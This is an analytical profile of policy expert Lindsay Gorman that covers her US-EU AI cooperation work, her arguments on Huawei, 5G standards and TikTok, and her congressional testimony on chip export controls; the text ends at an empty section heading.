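# Lindsay Gorman on AI, democracy and US-China technology competition

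## Gorman's career, central argument and White House work on AI

Lindsay Gorman is a physicist by training who works on emerging technology, especially AI, and on US-China competition over it. As of mid-2026 she is managing director and senior fellow of the technology programme at the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a Washington think tank that focuses on relations between the United States and Europe. She returned to GMF after leaving an earlier post there for the Biden White House, where she worked on AI cooperation with the European Union.

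Gorman's staff biography at the German Marshall Fund lists a bachelor's degree in physics from Princeton, a master's in applied physics from Stanford and published experiments on topological insulators, materials that conduct electricity on their surface but not inside. In 2007 she joined a team in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build cars that could drive themselves through city streets. The team worked out how an ordinary Ford's controls functioned and fitted the car with radar and electronic driving controls. Gorman built machine-learning systems for it, according to a German Marshall Fund author note.

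She then moved towards policy. She founded a consulting firm, Politech Advisory, that worked with start-ups and venture capital, and she advised Senator Mark Warner on technology. According to an older National Press Foundation biography, she also had a first spell at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and worked for the National Academy of Sciences on unofficial nuclear and cyber security talks with Chinese and Russian experts. By 2020 she was at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a GMF initiative that studies how authoritarian states interfere in democracies and how to respond.

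The biographies give no dates for Gorman's post in the Biden White House. She took part in an Alliance for Securing Democracy event around the start of 2021, and by October 2022 the Alliance was again describing her as its senior fellow for emerging technologies. She probably held the White House post between those dates.

### Technology as national power

Gorman's central claim is that leadership in technology is a form of national power. In the German Marshall Fund's *Ensuring US Leadership in the Critical and Emerging Technologies*, her statement to a House committee in July 2023, she called it "a dominant mode of national power" and said it drives economies, advances militaries, and lets the leader write the global rules. The first two views are common. The third ties technology to political values, and most of her case for working with allies rests on it.

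This happens partly through technical standards, the agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together. Standards can favour some designs, patents and values over others. A company that leads in a technology has the engineers and patents to press for its own design. If that design makes it easy to monitor users, countries that buy products built to that standard may get the monitoring too. Gorman pointed to Chinese face-recognition systems meant to identify Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. She argued that Chinese companies were exporting technology along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, while writing their values into international standards. She calls the wider danger techno-authoritarianism, in which an autocratic state uses digital technology to watch, censor and control people, and exports the tools and rules that make this possible.

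How far one state can steer standards is disputed. Tim Rühlig of the German Council on Foreign Relations, who sat on the same panel as Gorman at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Europe, the United States, and Relations with China* (2023), described standards as voluntary specifications that private companies mostly write and often adopt by consensus, which makes them an unlikely tool of domination. Rühlig did not think practice fully matched this ideal, and regarded China's state-centred approach as a real challenge. Rühlig also testified that China submitted the most contributions to the 5G standard but had slightly fewer accepted than EU companies. This weakens the simplest version of Gorman's claim, because heavy participation in a standards body is stronger evidence of ambition than of control.

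Gorman set out an early form of the argument in *A Silicon Curtain is Descending*, a 2019 German Marshall Fund essay. She wrote that after the Berlin Wall fell, many people came to believe that more connection meant more freedom. Her counterexample was China, where the internet arrived with "the seeds of control" already in it. She warned of a "silicon curtain" between a free internet and a controlled one, and gave two reasons why AI might favour the controlling side. First, autocracies can gather personal data unrestricted by strong privacy laws and use large numbers of low-paid workers to label it. Second, they can use systems whose decisions nobody can explain, whereas a democratic government has to justify a refused loan in court.

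The data argument is dated because it treats AI systems as classifiers that learn from labelled examples, such as pictures with and without a stoplight, while today's language models learn much of what they know from unlabelled text. The explanation problem has remained more relevant. Gorman wanted democracies to invest jointly in "explainable" AI and in privacy-preserving machine learning, which learns from sensitive data without exposing the people in it. She worried most that democracies would lose influence over states that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian if they could no longer offer those states both liberal values and the stronger economy.

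Other writers draw the same line between "techno-democracies" and "techno-autocracies". The first term appears in the title of *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Gorman herself contrasted a democratic internet with an authoritarian one in these years. She developed the contrast in a 2020 report for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, *A Future Internet for Democracies*. She argued there that Western governments worried too much about spying through Chinese equipment and too little about the other consequences of using it. In her view, whoever builds the networks gains an advantage in the applications that run on them, and then in how governments regulate both.

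Gorman also recommended in that report that the National Security Council (NSC) have a technology directorate, whose director would hold a joint appointment at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Her own White House job later spanned those two offices, though nothing shows that the recommendation created the post. She favoured working with allies through the "D10", a British idea for a group of ten democracies, but the council she went on to work on had only two members.

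### The Trade and Technology Council

The Trade and Technology Council (TTC) was a forum in which the United States and the European Union coordinated policy on trade and technology, including AI. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA, 2024), European officials proposed the council after a planned transatlantic free-trade deal had collapsed and President Trump had imposed tariffs, because they wanted to keep the two sides talking without the stakes of a trade treaty. The first Trump administration ignored the invitation. The Biden administration accepted it and helped design the council, which leaders launched at a summit in Brussels in June 2021, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy*.

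EU commissioners and US cabinet secretaries met about twice a year, and ten working groups did the work between meetings. According to a summary republished by IEU Monitoring, the two sides agreed at their first meeting, in Pittsburgh in September 2021, to cooperate on export controls, investment screening, semiconductor supply chains and standards for new technologies, including AI.

The United States and the EU wanted somewhat different things from the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). European officials had hoped for easier trade. A less explicit aim, described in the Institut Montaigne's *Lessons from the TTC for Europe's Foreign Economic Policy*, was a common Western position on China. In *European Approaches and Transatlantic Opportunities for Emerging Technology Competitiveness*, Gorman (2023) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that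 rivalry with China drove American technology policy, while for Europe the contest was "far less of a zero sum game". The EU preferred rules that apply to every company regardless of country, and many Europeans also distrusted American technology firms. Gorman still judged that the two sides were converging.

Gorman's testimony is also the fullest account of what the AI group, formally a sub-working group, produced. It began with the Pittsburgh statement, in which the two sides acknowledged that AI could threaten "shared values and fundamental freedoms" if people developed it irresponsibly or misused it, and declared their intention to build trustworthy systems that respect human rights. The effect of that commitment depends on what "trustworthy" means in practice. The passage Gorman quoted does not mention China.

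The joint roadmap of December 2022 addressed that problem. It covered shared terms for trustworthy AI, tools for measuring it, categories of risk and harm, and coordination on AI standards. The EU and the United States both based their approaches on risk, but the EU was writing a binding law while the United States had only voluntary guidance, and the roadmap could not close that gap. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four tiers, from banned uses such as social scoring down to uses that it does not regulate. The US guidance consisted of a risk framework from its standards institute, NIST, and a White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". If the two governments at least define and measure risk alike, a developer may be able to test a system once for both markets.

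By June 2023 American and European officials were drafting a voluntary code of conduct for AI, to be used until legislation arrived. Gorman expected it to contribute to the Hiroshima process, the G7's talks on AI, and the G7 published a code for developers of advanced AI that October. The AI group also produced joint analyses of AI's effect on labour, and commitments to develop AI techniques that protect privacy.

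This record gives Gorman's argument modest support. Two large democratic powers agreed on a vocabulary and a work plan within about 18 months, but the record contains no case in which the group's work changed a law or stopped a harmful product.

### How much of it was Gorman's work

The biographies credit Gorman with more than her testimony does. GMF says she "founded and led" the AI cooperation workstream, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Lindsay Gorman*, the biography for its 2023 hearing, uses the same phrase. In her written testimony for that hearing, Gorman said she was part of the team that set up the TTC and was the US lead for its work on AI. Speaking to the commissioners, she shortened this to "I led the TTC's work on AI". The written version is the most careful, since the TTC was a joint council with the EU, which presumably had its own lead. The biographies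 also differ on her wider role. GMF says she "crafted" US technology competition strategy, while the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Lindsay Gorman* says she "helped craft" it.

These claims are compatible, since one person can help to set up a council, start its AI group and lead one side of it, but some are better supported than others. PISM's *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, independently confirms that the council brought the two sides closer on AI terminology, but it doesn't name the officials who did the work. The evidence that Gorman led the American side therefore consists of her own account and biographies of the kind that institutions usually take from their subjects. Her account has some credibility because she gave it on the record, to a commission that Congress created, about events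 that many colleagues had witnessed.

Gorman may well have shaped the roadmap, but she was back at the Alliance by October 2022 and was apparently no longer the US lead when the two governments published it that December. Her successors deserve at least part of the credit for the later code of conduct and labour analyses.

### The Quad and the democracy agenda

Gorman's second international assignment was with the Quad, a grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia that also cooperates on emerging technology. By her account, she led the US delegation in its work on horizon scanning, the systematic search for technologies that may become important. Joint scanning matters to her wider argument because allies who disagree about which technologies are dangerous are unlikely to agree on restricting them. In her January 2024 *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Banking,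 Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Gorman (2024) called the effort "a first step" that needed more resources, a more permanent commitment and, in time, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

The Advancing Technology for Democracy agenda was part of the Presidential Initiative for Democratic Renewal, a Biden programme for supporting democracy abroad. According to the commission's biography of Gorman, the agenda covered multilateral initiatives on export controls, privacy-preserving AI and "democracy-affirming technologies". The commission's and GMF's biographies both call her the agenda's "principal architect". Gorman did not make that claim in her testimony of June 2023 or January 2024, so it rests on the biographies alone. The agenda's contents fit her earlier writing, since privacy-preserving machine learning was one of the two technical remedies in her 2019 essay.

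Some related activity was closer to promotion than to policy. Kemba Walden, then acting national cyber director, spoke at the close of a worldwide competition for entrepreneurs that the State Department had run with Spain's IE University. In *Remarks for Acting NCD Walden Tech4Democracy Grand Challenge Event*, Walden (2023) said the competition had included events on five continents. She linked it to Biden's 2021 Summit for Democracy and credited the ideas to the participants rather than the government.

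### Critics, funding and the end of the meetings

By 2023 critics were complaining that the TTC was slow and that its agreements were not binding. Gorman did not deny either point, but replied that she knew "from personal experience" how long it takes to set up an international body, even when leaders on both sides want it. She said the lasting links between officials, which she called "connective tissue", were valuable in themselves. She added that the EU and India had already copied the model with a council of their own.

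Gorman's reply has some merit. PISM judged the council's successes limited but found that it had greatly improved the exchange of information. It also credited the council with a 6G roadmap, an early-warning mechanism for semiconductor shortages and a shared method for analysing foreign disinformation. Such results take time when officials have never worked together. But the reply is hard to test, since one can always say that a young institution needs more time. Gorman was also defending a body she had helped to build. Her reply doesn't address another complaint that PISM reports, that the council seldom dealt with trade despite its name. Doubts in Washington crossed party lines. The conservative Heritage Foundation questioned the point of the council, some Democrats found it inefficient, and observers expected a review even if Kamala Harris won the presidency.

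In June 2023, and again in January 2024, Gorman asked Congress to give the TTC its own line in the State Department and foreign operations budget for five to ten years, so that Congress could protect the council from "changing political winds in the United States". She was right about the danger, but a budget line that pays for staff and joint projects cannot make cabinet secretaries attend meetings.

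The ministers met for the sixth time in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, less than three months after Gorman's second request. Table.Media's *Review of the EU-US TTC* (2024) described the council's record as "a policy of small steps" and called the meeting the last for the time being. Before the US election that November, the American Enterprise Institute's *The Trade and Technology Council, RIP* pointed out that the two sides had kept up formal dialogues since the first President Bush, and predicted that some such forum would survive a Biden victory. Under Trump, it warned, Europe should expect "demands, not discussion". This history supports Gorman's case in that transatlantic ties outlast particular forums, but weakens it in that the forums themselves have not lasted.

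Trump won, and the council was closely associated with Biden. *The Future of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (Belton and Gruenig, 2025) describes its launch as a signal that the Biden administration meant to repair relations with Europe. The shared approach to AI also weakened. On his first day back in office, Trump repealed a Biden measure on AI security, while the EU kept its binding AI Act. By March 2025, the council meeting due in late 2024 or early 2025 had not taken place. PISM thought it most likely that Washington would never formally abolish the council but would simply stop attending, much as the first Trump administration had left the original European proposal unanswered. Later in 2025, the Institut Montaigne doubted that such coordination was still viable, given new American tariffs and the administration's open disparagement of Europe.

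## Huawei, 5G and TikTok: Chinese suppliers in democratic countries

Much of the cooperation Gorman wanted among democracies concerned Chinese companies that sell to them. Her two main examples are Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment, and TikTok, ByteDance's video app. She regards both as untrusted vendors, meaning technology suppliers that a government considers unsafe because a foreign state could compel them to spy, censor or cut off service. A company can meet this definition without having done anything wrong.

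### Why the home government matters

Gorman's reasoning starts with the power a state has over its own companies. In an Atlantic article, republished by Defense One as *5G Is Where China and the West Finally Diverge* (2020), she wrote that China's National Intelligence Law obliges Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, to hand over data or disrupt networks if the Communist Party demands it. In the report *A Future Internet For Democracies* (2020), she added that no Chinese company could meaningfully refuse the party anyway. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal estimate of "as much as $75 billion" in state support for Huawei, while the report makes the stronger claim of "over $75 billion".

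Democratic governments, like China's, demand data from companies. In April 2023, Gorman told an Australian Senate committee on foreign interference through social media that a company in a democracy can ask an independent court to reject such a demand, which a company in China cannot do (Gorman 2023, *China's Influence Operations*).

What the state gains from this power depends on the product. An app maker can collect users' data and decide what they see. A network equipment maker may be able to copy the traffic that passes through its equipment, or shut the network down with a hidden "kill switch". 5G makes this harder to rule out, because more of the network runs on software that the manufacturer updates remotely. Senator Mark Warner, Gorman's former employer, said that any safe Chinese product was "one firmware update away" from being unsafe, and Gorman used the phrase as a heading in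 her report.

Britain's experience supports her argument. It had a dedicated body to examine Huawei's code, but a 2019 review found that the inspectors could not be confident they were reading the code that ran in British networks. In January 2020 Britain nevertheless tried a partial ban, keeping Huawei out of the sensitive parts of the network, including the core, and capping high-risk suppliers at 35 per cent of the access network, which connects users' devices to the core. This protects secrets only if engineers can seal off the sensitive parts from the access network. Simeon Gilding, a former Australian signals intelligence official, wrote that Australia had tried to design such controls and failed. It banned Huawei and ZTE from 5G in 2018. By July 2020 Britain had also abandoned its partial ban, and ordered operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and, by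 2027, to remove what they had.

Gorman also warned that countries could come to depend on Chinese suppliers. She reported that Huawei could undercut its competitors by 20 to 30 per cent. If Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung lose too many sales, she argued, they may not survive to build the next generation of networks, and Chinese suppliers' share of a country's network could reach 80 or 90 per cent. China could then gain concessions merely by threatening to cut off service.

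Gorman warns that a Chinese supplier could switch off a network it had built. Her testimony to a House subcommittee in early 2024, *Securing Communications Networks from Foreign Adversaries*, calls this risk "not theoretical". Her main precedent is Vietnam, which disputes China's claims in the South China Sea. Chinese investors froze energy projects in Vietnam in 2014, and in 2016 hackers attributed to mainland China took over screens and sound systems at two airports. These events show that China will use economic pressure, and probably hacking, against a neighbour, but they don't show a Chinese supplier switching off its own network.

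In a July 2023 House statement published by the German Marshall Fund, Gorman said that two North American telecom equipment companies, Lucent and Nortel, had "cornered the market" in the 1990s, that by 2008 Nortel was bankrupt and Lucent sold, and that Huawei's 5G technology was now in over 50 countries. Her dates are slightly off, since Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006 and Nortel filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2009. "Cornered" is also too strong, because Ericsson and Nokia were already large suppliers. The statement gives no source for the 50 countries, and the number shows little about how much any of them relies on Huawei. In early 2024 Gorman gave a more informative figure, that Chinese vendors accounted for more than half of the 5G equipment installed in Europe in 2022, two years after Britain and France had moved to phase Huawei out.

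### Standards and the polar-code vote

*The U.S. Needs to Get in the Standards Game* (Gorman, 2020), an article for the legal site Lawfare, describes two votes in 2016 at 3GPP, the body in which companies draw up mobile standards. The votes were on methods for correcting errors in 5G transmissions. In the first, the companies chose a method from the American firm Qualcomm, with the support of Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker. By Gorman's account, Lenovo then faced an online outcry in China over its "unpatriotic vote". In the vote on a second part of the standard, Lenovo backed Huawei's method, polar coding, which won. Lenovo's founder later wrote that Chinese companies should be united.

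Gorman takes this as a sign that national loyalty can override engineering judgement in standards bodies that depend on it. The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Her own report dates the founder's statement to 2018, more than a year after the votes, so it doesn't reliably show why Lenovo voted as it did in 2016. The final standard was also a compromise that used Qualcomm's method in one part and Huawei's in another.

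A company whose patents enter a standard collects fees from everyone who uses that standard. Qualcomm earned $5.2 billion from such fees in 2018, more than a fifth of its revenue. Countries that ban Huawei's equipment may still pay for its patents.

Gorman worries more about standards that shape how people use a technology. Her examples come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which governments have more say than in 3GPP. In 2019 the ITU adopted a design for smart street lights, proposed by ZTE and China Mobile, with an option to add video monitoring. A draft on facial recognition called for databases that record features such as race and skin colour. Huawei also proposed a "New IP" to replace the internet's basic protocol, which Gorman said would give governments more control over what citizens can reach online.

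Other critics share Rühlig's doubt that a large presence in these bodies amounts to control. Gorman counted 174 Chinese members of 3GPP against 93 American ones, and twice as many Chinese as American chairs in the ITU groups she examined. ITIF (2023), a Washington technology think tank, answered similar arguments by saying that a chair can shape an agenda but cannot make members accept a proposal. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that nobody has to use a bad standard even if it is adopted. CSIS's *Can Telephones Race?* judged that the United States was "holding its own" in these bodies and that talk of a 5G race was overstated. In the Atlantic Council report *Forging the 5G future*, however, Luong (2024) saw China "rapidly" emerging as the leader in the technology.

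Gorman's report partly answers Carnegie by finding that China writes clauses on standards into its Belt and Road agreements. A poorer country may therefore accept a Chinese standard as part of a larger deal, so a standard that is voluntary on paper is less so in practice. This makes the surveillance examples more worrying than the polar-code vote, because the countries most likely to adopt the surveillance designs often have the weakest protections against misuse.

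### What Gorman wanted done about Huawei

In the Atlantic article, Gorman mainly argued that the United States and Europe should treat 5G as a shared security problem. She wrote that European officials saw it as a consumer or trade matter, and that President Trump encouraged this view by hinting that he might ease restrictions on Huawei in return for trade concessions.

The Lawfare article made more specific proposals on standards. It called on democracies to send more people to the standards bodies, monitor China's coordinated efforts there and share what they learn. It also urged them to oppose standards that threaten civil liberties and offer their own, for example on the security of connected devices. Gorman wanted governments to stay out of areas where companies already do well. In her report, she recognised the risk that governments that organise their companies' votes may politicise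 the bodies they want to protect.

*A Future Internet for Democracies* contains 47 recommendations, several of which deal with the cost of leaving Huawei. Gorman proposed a $500 million international fund for secure networks, and plans to help countries replace risky equipment without economic harm. Under another proposal, NATO members could count some of their spending on secure 5G towards the alliance's defence target. She also backed Open RAN, a way of building mobile networks from interchangeable parts, so that new suppliers could enter the market. A proposed "trusted internet" certificate would be based on the Prague Proposals, a set of 5G security principles from 2019 that include the rule of law in a supplier's home country as a factor but don't name any company.

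Some of this resembles later US policy. Gorman told the House in 2024 that a US government lender had committed up to $500 million to a Vodafone-led group building a network in Ethiopia without Huawei or ZTE. Such financing matters because a ban alone leaves poorer countries paying more for their networks.

### One framework for apps

Gorman objected to Washington's handling of TikTok for the same reason. In Australia she said that the United States had been "late to the game". It began to raise concerns when the app took off in 2018 and 2019, but had still not settled the matter when TikTok had 150 million American users and a ban had become very hard to contemplate. By then ByteDance was promoting another app, Lemon8.

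Gorman wanted two layers of rules instead. The first would limit the personal data that any platform may collect. The second would apply to platforms tied to authoritarian states and would depend on the platform's size, degree of foreign ownership and type of service. A shopping app, for instance, mainly puts data at risk, while an app like TikTok also chooses what its users watch. She would have barred all apps based in authoritarian countries from government devices, which she called "a no-brainer".

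Gorman repeated the proposal to the Senate Banking Committee in January 2024, saying that "TikTok and Huawei are not one-offs". She asked Congress to pass a risk-based framework and to develop a common one with allies. She also asked for a federal privacy law, though she said that privacy rules alone would not stop technology espionage. In the House testimony soon afterwards, she supported such a law partly because data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, can sell it to foreign buyers. A hostile state might therefore buy much of the data it could have taken from an app. She wanted brokers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and disclose foreign ties.

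Gorman preferred a forced sale of TikTok to a ban. US officials had set a precedent in 2019 by requiring the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr to sell it. She doubted that Washington alone could force ByteDance to sell TikTok, because China had said it would oppose a sale. She hoped that pressure from several countries would change China's position.

### From a ban to a sale

Congress passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok by 19 January 2025 or lose access to the American market. According to DFRLab's *What the TikTok ban and Xiaohongshu's brief popularity reveal about US-China relations* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law days before the deadline. TikTok went offline late on 18 January and returned the next day after Trump intervened.

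By then many users had moved to RedNote, a Chinese app that stores its data in China. In NBC New York's *Chinese TikTok alternative RedNote could pose greater security risks, experts say*, Gorman blamed the lack of a federal privacy law for leaving Americans exposed. She was less alarmed about RedNote itself, because few apps become as popular as TikTok and the threat is "proportional to the size of the user base". That fits her risk-based approach, but she had also complained that Washington acted too late on TikTok, and waiting for another app to grow large could repeat that mistake.

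The law could also apply to apps other than TikTok. A US official told CBS News that RedNote appeared to be the kind of app it covered and could face the same choice (*As "TikTok refugees" flock to RedNote*). In that respect, Congress had moved towards Gorman's general framework.

The sale took almost another year. NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025) reported the signing in December 2025, and Techdirt's *TikTok Deal Done And It's Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) reported that China had approved the deal. According to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026), control of the US business passed in January 2026 to a group that included Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake. In July the Justice Department concluded that TikTok was no longer a national security threat, and on 11 August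 the White House lifted the ban on TikTok on government devices.

Gorman was right that a sale would let TikTok keep operating, but too pessimistic about whether the United States could secure one alone. It is less clear whether the sale solved the problem. Techdirt argued that it worsened the main problems critics had raised about TikTok. The investors also include MGX, a state-backed firm from Abu Dhabi, which, like China, is not a democracy. Its stake deserves scrutiny by the test Gorman set out in Australia, but she has made no known public statement on the finished deal.

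The sale didn't cover Europe. In November 2026, Germany and Austria called for European owners to take over TikTok's EU business because the Chinese state might be able to access data (Constantin, 2026, *Germany, Austria want TikTok under EU ownership*). TikTok said the plan had no merit. Gorman had hoped for this kind of allied pressure in 2023, but it came ten months after the Americans had completed their own deal.

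### How much misuse is on record

Public evidence that China has used either company against a democracy is limited. In January 2020 Guillaume Poupard, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, said there was "no Huawei smoking gun" in Europe. Gorman quoted him in her report and replied that a state has good reason to behave well while other countries are still becoming dependent on its suppliers. She also cited reports of US intelligence that Huawei could reach data through the channel telecoms equipment provides for police wiretaps. This intelligence would be direct evidence of access, though not of spying, and the public cannot check it.

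The best-documented case against Huawei concerns the alleged theft of trade secrets. US prosecutors alleged that the company rewarded employees for stealing competitors' secrets, and that one engineer left a T-Mobile building with the arm of a phone-testing robot in a bag. Huawei said the employee had acted alone. The allegations bear on whether Huawei is honest, but they don't involve spying on a phone network for the state.

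Gorman told the Australian senators that TikTok had reportedly suppressed content unfavourable to the Communist Party and spied on journalists who covered the company. She also said that staff can reportedly make a chosen video go viral with a "heating" button, and that outsiders would find it extremely hard to detect if the party ordered them to use it. Her team had found that 78 Russian state media accounts on TikTok had more than 319 million likes, which she said made them more popular there than the New York Times. This compares 78 accounts with one newspaper, and although it shows that Russian propaganda has an audience on TikTok, it doesn't show that TikTok manipulated anything.

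Gorman's reply is reasonable as a case for precaution, especially for networks, which take years to replace. But if good behaviour counts as preparation and manipulation would leave no trace, a Chinese supplier could do almost nothing to clear itself. Gorman's framework would be fairer if she specified how a company could earn trust, such as by moving control of its software to another country.

### Speech and the "Great Firewall"

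Banning an app also removes a place where people speak. Gorman acknowledged in 2023 that American bans would face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment, and said it was "anyone's guess" how courts would rule. The Supreme Court has since upheld the 2024 law against such a challenge, but it did not decide whether laws of this kind are wise.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese technology regulation, argued in Project Syndicate's *The TikTok Boomerang* that the United States could end up building its own "Great Firewall" through successive bans. In the version that The Strategist published, Zhang compared serial bans to Whac-a-Mole. Gorman had used the same comparison in Australia, but to argue for a general framework. A framework would make the bans more consistent, but would not necessarily reduce their number and could well increase it.

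Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told NBC that strong consumer protection would have been better than "a knee-jerk reaction". Gorman also supports a privacy law but thinks it would not be enough, because it would not stop a foreign owner from shaping what users see. She responds to concerns about speech by supporting a forced sale, which would keep the app running. She has no known reply to Zhang's firewall argument, although her 2020 report warned democracies against "authoritarian mimicry".

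### Musk and American platforms

American-owned platforms can sway foreign politics as well. In January 2025, weeks before a German election, Elon Musk used X to stream a conversation with Alice Weidel, a leader of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). The Los Angeles Times article *Musk uses X livestream to amplify German far-right leader's views* (2025) described alarm across Europe. Fortune (2025) cited a study that found Weidel had more engagement on X than any other German political leader, and credited this partly to Musk's help. Engagement doesn't measure votes, but it suggests how much attention a platform's owner can direct.

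The German Marshall Fund's biography of Gorman lists BBC, CNN and Hill reports on Musk's political activity among her media appearances, but it gives only their headlines, so it does not show what she thought of his conduct. Her fullest known comments on political influence through social media came nearly two years earlier in Australia. Senator David Shoebridge pointed out that Russia had used Facebook and other American platforms to interfere in the 2016 US election. Gorman replied that those companies had since become better at tracking the networks behind such interference, and that an authoritarian state gains more influence by controlling a platform's algorithm than by using accounts on someone else's platform.

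Shoebridge then raised the large Saudi shareholding in Twitter. Gorman called it a concern and agreed that Twitter's cuts to its human rights staff added to that concern. She said that a headquarters in a democracy did not rule out "an overwhelming ownership influence", though she was not aware that anyone had seen such influence yet.

Musk's broadcast is a harder case for Gorman. Musk acted openly, whereas the fear about TikTok is that it could manipulate users covertly, and American courts can protect X from improper government demands. Yet Musk was an ally of the incoming US president, and German voters had no more say over X than over TikTok. Gorman's privacy rules would apply to X as to any other platform, but her second layer of rules covers only platforms tied to authoritarian states.

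## Testimony to Congress on controlling technology and competing with China

Gorman has pressed Congress to limit what democracies sell to China. The main tool for this is export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods or know-how to certain countries, firms or uses, or require a licence for it. She argued for them before a House committee on competition with China in July 2023 and the Senate Banking Committee in January 2024.

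In the Senate testimony, Gorman called for "techno-economic statecraft", her term for coordinating tools such as export controls, investment screening and public research funding in competition between states. She thought the United States could no longer just try to advance faster than China, and also had to hold China back in a few decisive technologies. To do that, she said, it had to control "capabilities, not only technologies". Controlling a capability means going beyond a ban on one chip to close other routes to the same result, such as renting the chip from a data centre abroad.

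### Why Cold War controls no longer fit

The older rules mostly aimed to keep dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, out of weapons programmes. Uranium suits such rules because it becomes usable in weapons only above a certain level of enrichment, so governments can set a threshold. Gorman argued that AI has no such threshold. The same computing capacity can run a language model, a drone swarm or a surveillance system. She compared AI to the internal combustion engine, for which nobody could say where civilian use ends.

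China also deliberately merges the two sectors under its policy of military-civil fusion. Companies and the armed forces share talent and research, and planners build military requirements into civilian infrastructure. American exporters therefore can't put much trust in a Chinese customer's promise to keep a product in civilian hands. At the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party hearing transcribed in *Commanding Heights* (2023), former counterintelligence chief William Evanina said he had never seen a Chinese company free of party ownership or influence.

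Gorman's remaining objection was that the old rules ignore non-military harms, such as human rights abuse and economic dependence. One example at the House hearing was Intellifusion, a Chinese company that used AI to monitor Uyghurs and had received American venture capital. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, added that 37 per cent of the money Chinese AI companies raised from 2015 to 2022 came from deals with at least one American investor. That figure includes the full value of each deal, so the Americans' own share was smaller.

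The genetics company BGI shows how the old approach can fail. In 2012 the US committee that reviews foreign investment let BGI buy Complete Genomics, a Californian firm. The Commerce Department later put several BGI affiliates on its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, because their genetic data could aid surveillance or reach the military. But BGI has more than 200 subsidiaries, and Gorman said most were not on the list. She blamed a "failure of imagination" about which industries would matter. That is a fair criticism of the 2012 decision, but the unlisted subsidiaries point to a simpler problem, which is that a company can create new ones faster than officials can list them.

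### Why the controls targeted chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and send across a border, but advanced chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. The controls of 7 October 2022 therefore restricted China's access to high-end chips, chipmaking tools and help from American specialists, as well as some foreign products made with American technology. Gorman called the controls "pioneering", but warned that with new advances, focusing on hardware might not be enough.

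She named several gaps in the controls. A Chinese developer could rent the restricted chips' processing power through cloud computing, and smugglers could bring in the chips themselves. The Netherlands and Japan had adopted similar controls, but Germany had not. The German firms Zeiss and Trumpf supply optics and lasers to ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. Dutch rules can cover ASML's finished machines, so the greater risk is that a Chinese toolmaker could buy the same components.

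The controls also used a threshold, despite Gorman's point that AI lacks one. They limited a chip's speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. This made the rules enforceable, but it also meant manufacturers knew exactly what they could still sell. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon offered China a version called the H800 that stayed within the limits. Washington blocked those sales a year later.

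### Analysis, enforcement and research

Gorman's main institutional proposal was a National Technology Competitiveness Analysis Center, based at the Commerce Department and drawing on the intelligence agencies, national laboratories and industry. The center would look for choke points, meaning technologies that China needs and only a few countries supply, and run war games to test how China might respond to technology controls.

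Gorman told the House Select Committee, "We're flying blind," and an exchange about LiDAR, the laser sensors in many self-driving cars, shows what she had in mind. Krishnamoorthi presented a Chinese newspaper's list of 35 choke points, with the leading companies for 25 of them in the United States, and asked how to keep LiDAR from China. Gorman replied that the list dated from about 2018, when American companies nearly dominated the market. By 2023 Chinese companies were making LiDAR and moving to a newer solid-state design. Controls imposed that late might only have encouraged them to leapfrog their American rivals.

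She made the same complaint to the Senate, saying the government lacked the tools to judge how a control would affect American businesses or China's capacity (Nextgov, *Enhanced analytics can make tech export controls more effective, experts say*, 2024). This is a surprising admission from a supporter of controls, and the best argument for her centre. It also means that in early 2024 nobody in government could say with much confidence whether the chip controls were worth their cost.

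Enforcement falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency in the Commerce Department. The Foundation for American Innovation's *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition* put annual licence requests at 40,000, double the number ten years earlier, and said funding had not kept up. The administration had asked for $31 million more for BIS in 2024, but nearly $17 million of that would only cover inflation. Gorman wanted Congress to grant the full request and add another $14 million for priorities the request left out.

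She also wanted BIS to use software that maps links between companies to detect new shell companies and smuggling networks. As evidence, she said such software had cut the US Army's working hours on one logistics task by 88 per cent. That figure comes from the software vendor's website, and the Army was tracking its own spare parts, which nobody was trying to hide. Gorman conceded that data on smuggling would be harder to obtain. Her suggestion that controlled hardware could report its own location would partly avoid this difficulty.

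Besides controls on technology, Gorman asked the House for more visas for skilled workers and steady funding for research too risky for private investors. She said public research had produced most of the technology in the iPhone, from the touchscreen to GPS. Republican Andy Barr warned against copying China's central planning, while Democrats complained that the House budget cut the science funding that Congress had promised in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. Gorman was closer to the Democrats, though she wanted officials to keep revising which technologies they backed.

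### Why one country's ban can fail

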